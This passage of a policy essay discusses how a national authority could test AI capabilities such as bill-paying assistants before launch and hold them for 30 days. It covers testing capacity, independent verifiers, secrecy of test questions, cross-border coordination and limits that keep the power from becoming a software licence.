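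Suppose an authority receives 40 notices a year, and each takes two testers three weeks. That is 240 weeks of work, enough for five or six full-time testers before allowing for sickness and turnover. The authority would also need lawyers and someone who understands payments. These numbers are invented, but at roughly this workload a modest office could probably handle a short list of capabilities, while a long list would need a large one. As the Institute for Security and Technology says, a gate on whole models binds only as far as the testing agency's capacity allows. This is even more true of a gate on capabilities, because the authority's silence counts as consent.

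Private testers could fill the gap. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, argues for a competitive market of independent verifiers who answer for real-world results. But companies may choose the most lenient verifier. The authority could prevent this by assigning a tester to each company and charging the company a fixed fee. It would still need its own staff to repeat some of the tests. American aviation regulators delegate much of their certification work to manufacturers, and investigators criticised that arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

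Testers need accounts of every type the public can have, a local connection and phone number, and access through the API as well as the app. The company should lift its limits on requests and keep the tested version unchanged until the tests end, or testers may spend a week examining a model that has already been replaced. Testers should also see logs of what the assistant tried to do, since an attempted payment may have failed only by luck.

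Running a hold gives the authority valuable secrets. Details of an unreleased feature can move a share price, and a list of successful attacks would help thieves. The authority should store both on separate systems, record who opens them and bar its testers for some time from working for competitors. It should also withhold the exact test questions from the company, which could otherwise train the model to pass them without making it safer. The authority should publish what it tests and the pass mark, but keep a fresh set of questions for the final attempt.

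### Coordination between countries

In January 2026, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the United Kingdom and the EU questioned X about Grok. Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, also examined the chatbot for possible breaches of privacy law (ANPD technical note, 2026). Much of the technical work must have overlapped, because they were all looking at the same system.

Authorities could share a common set of tests and accept each other's results, while each still makes its own decision. The core of the payments test would be the same everywhere, and each country would add its own languages, banks and types of fraud. One set of 3,000 attempts could then serve ten countries. The authorities would need to agree on confidentiality and promise to use each other's findings only for safety.

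Sharing results is safer than sharing the power to hold a launch. If one country's order stopped a launch everywhere, the most cautious or most repressive government would decide for the rest of the world. Requests like Somalia's, which asked Meta to delay usernames worldwide, should be refused. A hold should apply only within the authority's own territory, although other governments may well copy it.

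Coordination among one country's regulators can be just as hard. A bill-paying assistant concerns the central bank, the privacy regulator and possibly the consumer agency. Unless one of them leads and collects the others' objections within the same 30 days, the company may pass one review and then have to start another.

### Whether the power becomes a licence for software

Critics can fairly object that a company that must notify the government and wait 30 days already needs a kind of licence, even if the rule is called a hold. Licensing was once respectable even in the industry. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful frontier models before American politics turned against regulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But those proposals concerned a few very powerful models, while a power over capabilities could spread to ordinary apps, one addition at a time.

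The best protection is a closed list of capabilities that only the legislature can extend. Each entry should expire after, say, three years unless the legislature renews it on the basis of published results. It also helps if the authority's silence counts as consent, because under an ordinary licence the company has to wait for approval. Requiring the authority to show a specific risk and having the hold expire help too, because together they let the company launch if the authority does nothing.

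The standard can be lenient and still be useful. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) compare approval before launch, withdrawal after launch and liability for damage. They find that approval rules should be lenient wherever governments use them, and that they are most useful for products with large benefits to society, which companies might not develop for fear of lawsuits. For products with small wider benefits, they would rely more on liability. Most new chatbot features probably belong in this second group and should never appear on the list.

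Companies may also hesitate to build something if the government can change its mind at any time. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that this fear can stop even useful projects, and that a regulator sometimes does better by promising not to look again. A complete promise would be reckless for AI, but a narrower one would work. Once a capability has passed, the authority couldn't hold it again on the same ground for a year unless new evidence emerged or the product changed materially.

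Several other safeguards are weaker than they sound. A minister's promise that the government will use the power sparingly doesn't bind the next minister. A right of appeal is of little use if the ruling comes after the product is out of date. Making the review voluntary doesn't help if launching without one can lead to an investigation, which is a risk in South Korea's scheme. A company's consent proves little when the same government can hurt its other businesses.

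These rules do not cover informal requests, such as a telephone call. An official who can impose a formal hold may get the same result by hinting at one, and then there is no order to publish, no deadline and nothing to appeal against. WhatsApp's promise to wait gave India's ministry much of that advantage, even though the letter became public. The law should therefore state that an informal request to delay a listed capability has no legal effect, and should require the authority to publish every such request within a week. Companies should have to publish them too, since often nobody else outside the authority knows about them. Some companies will still keep quiet to stay on good terms with the government.
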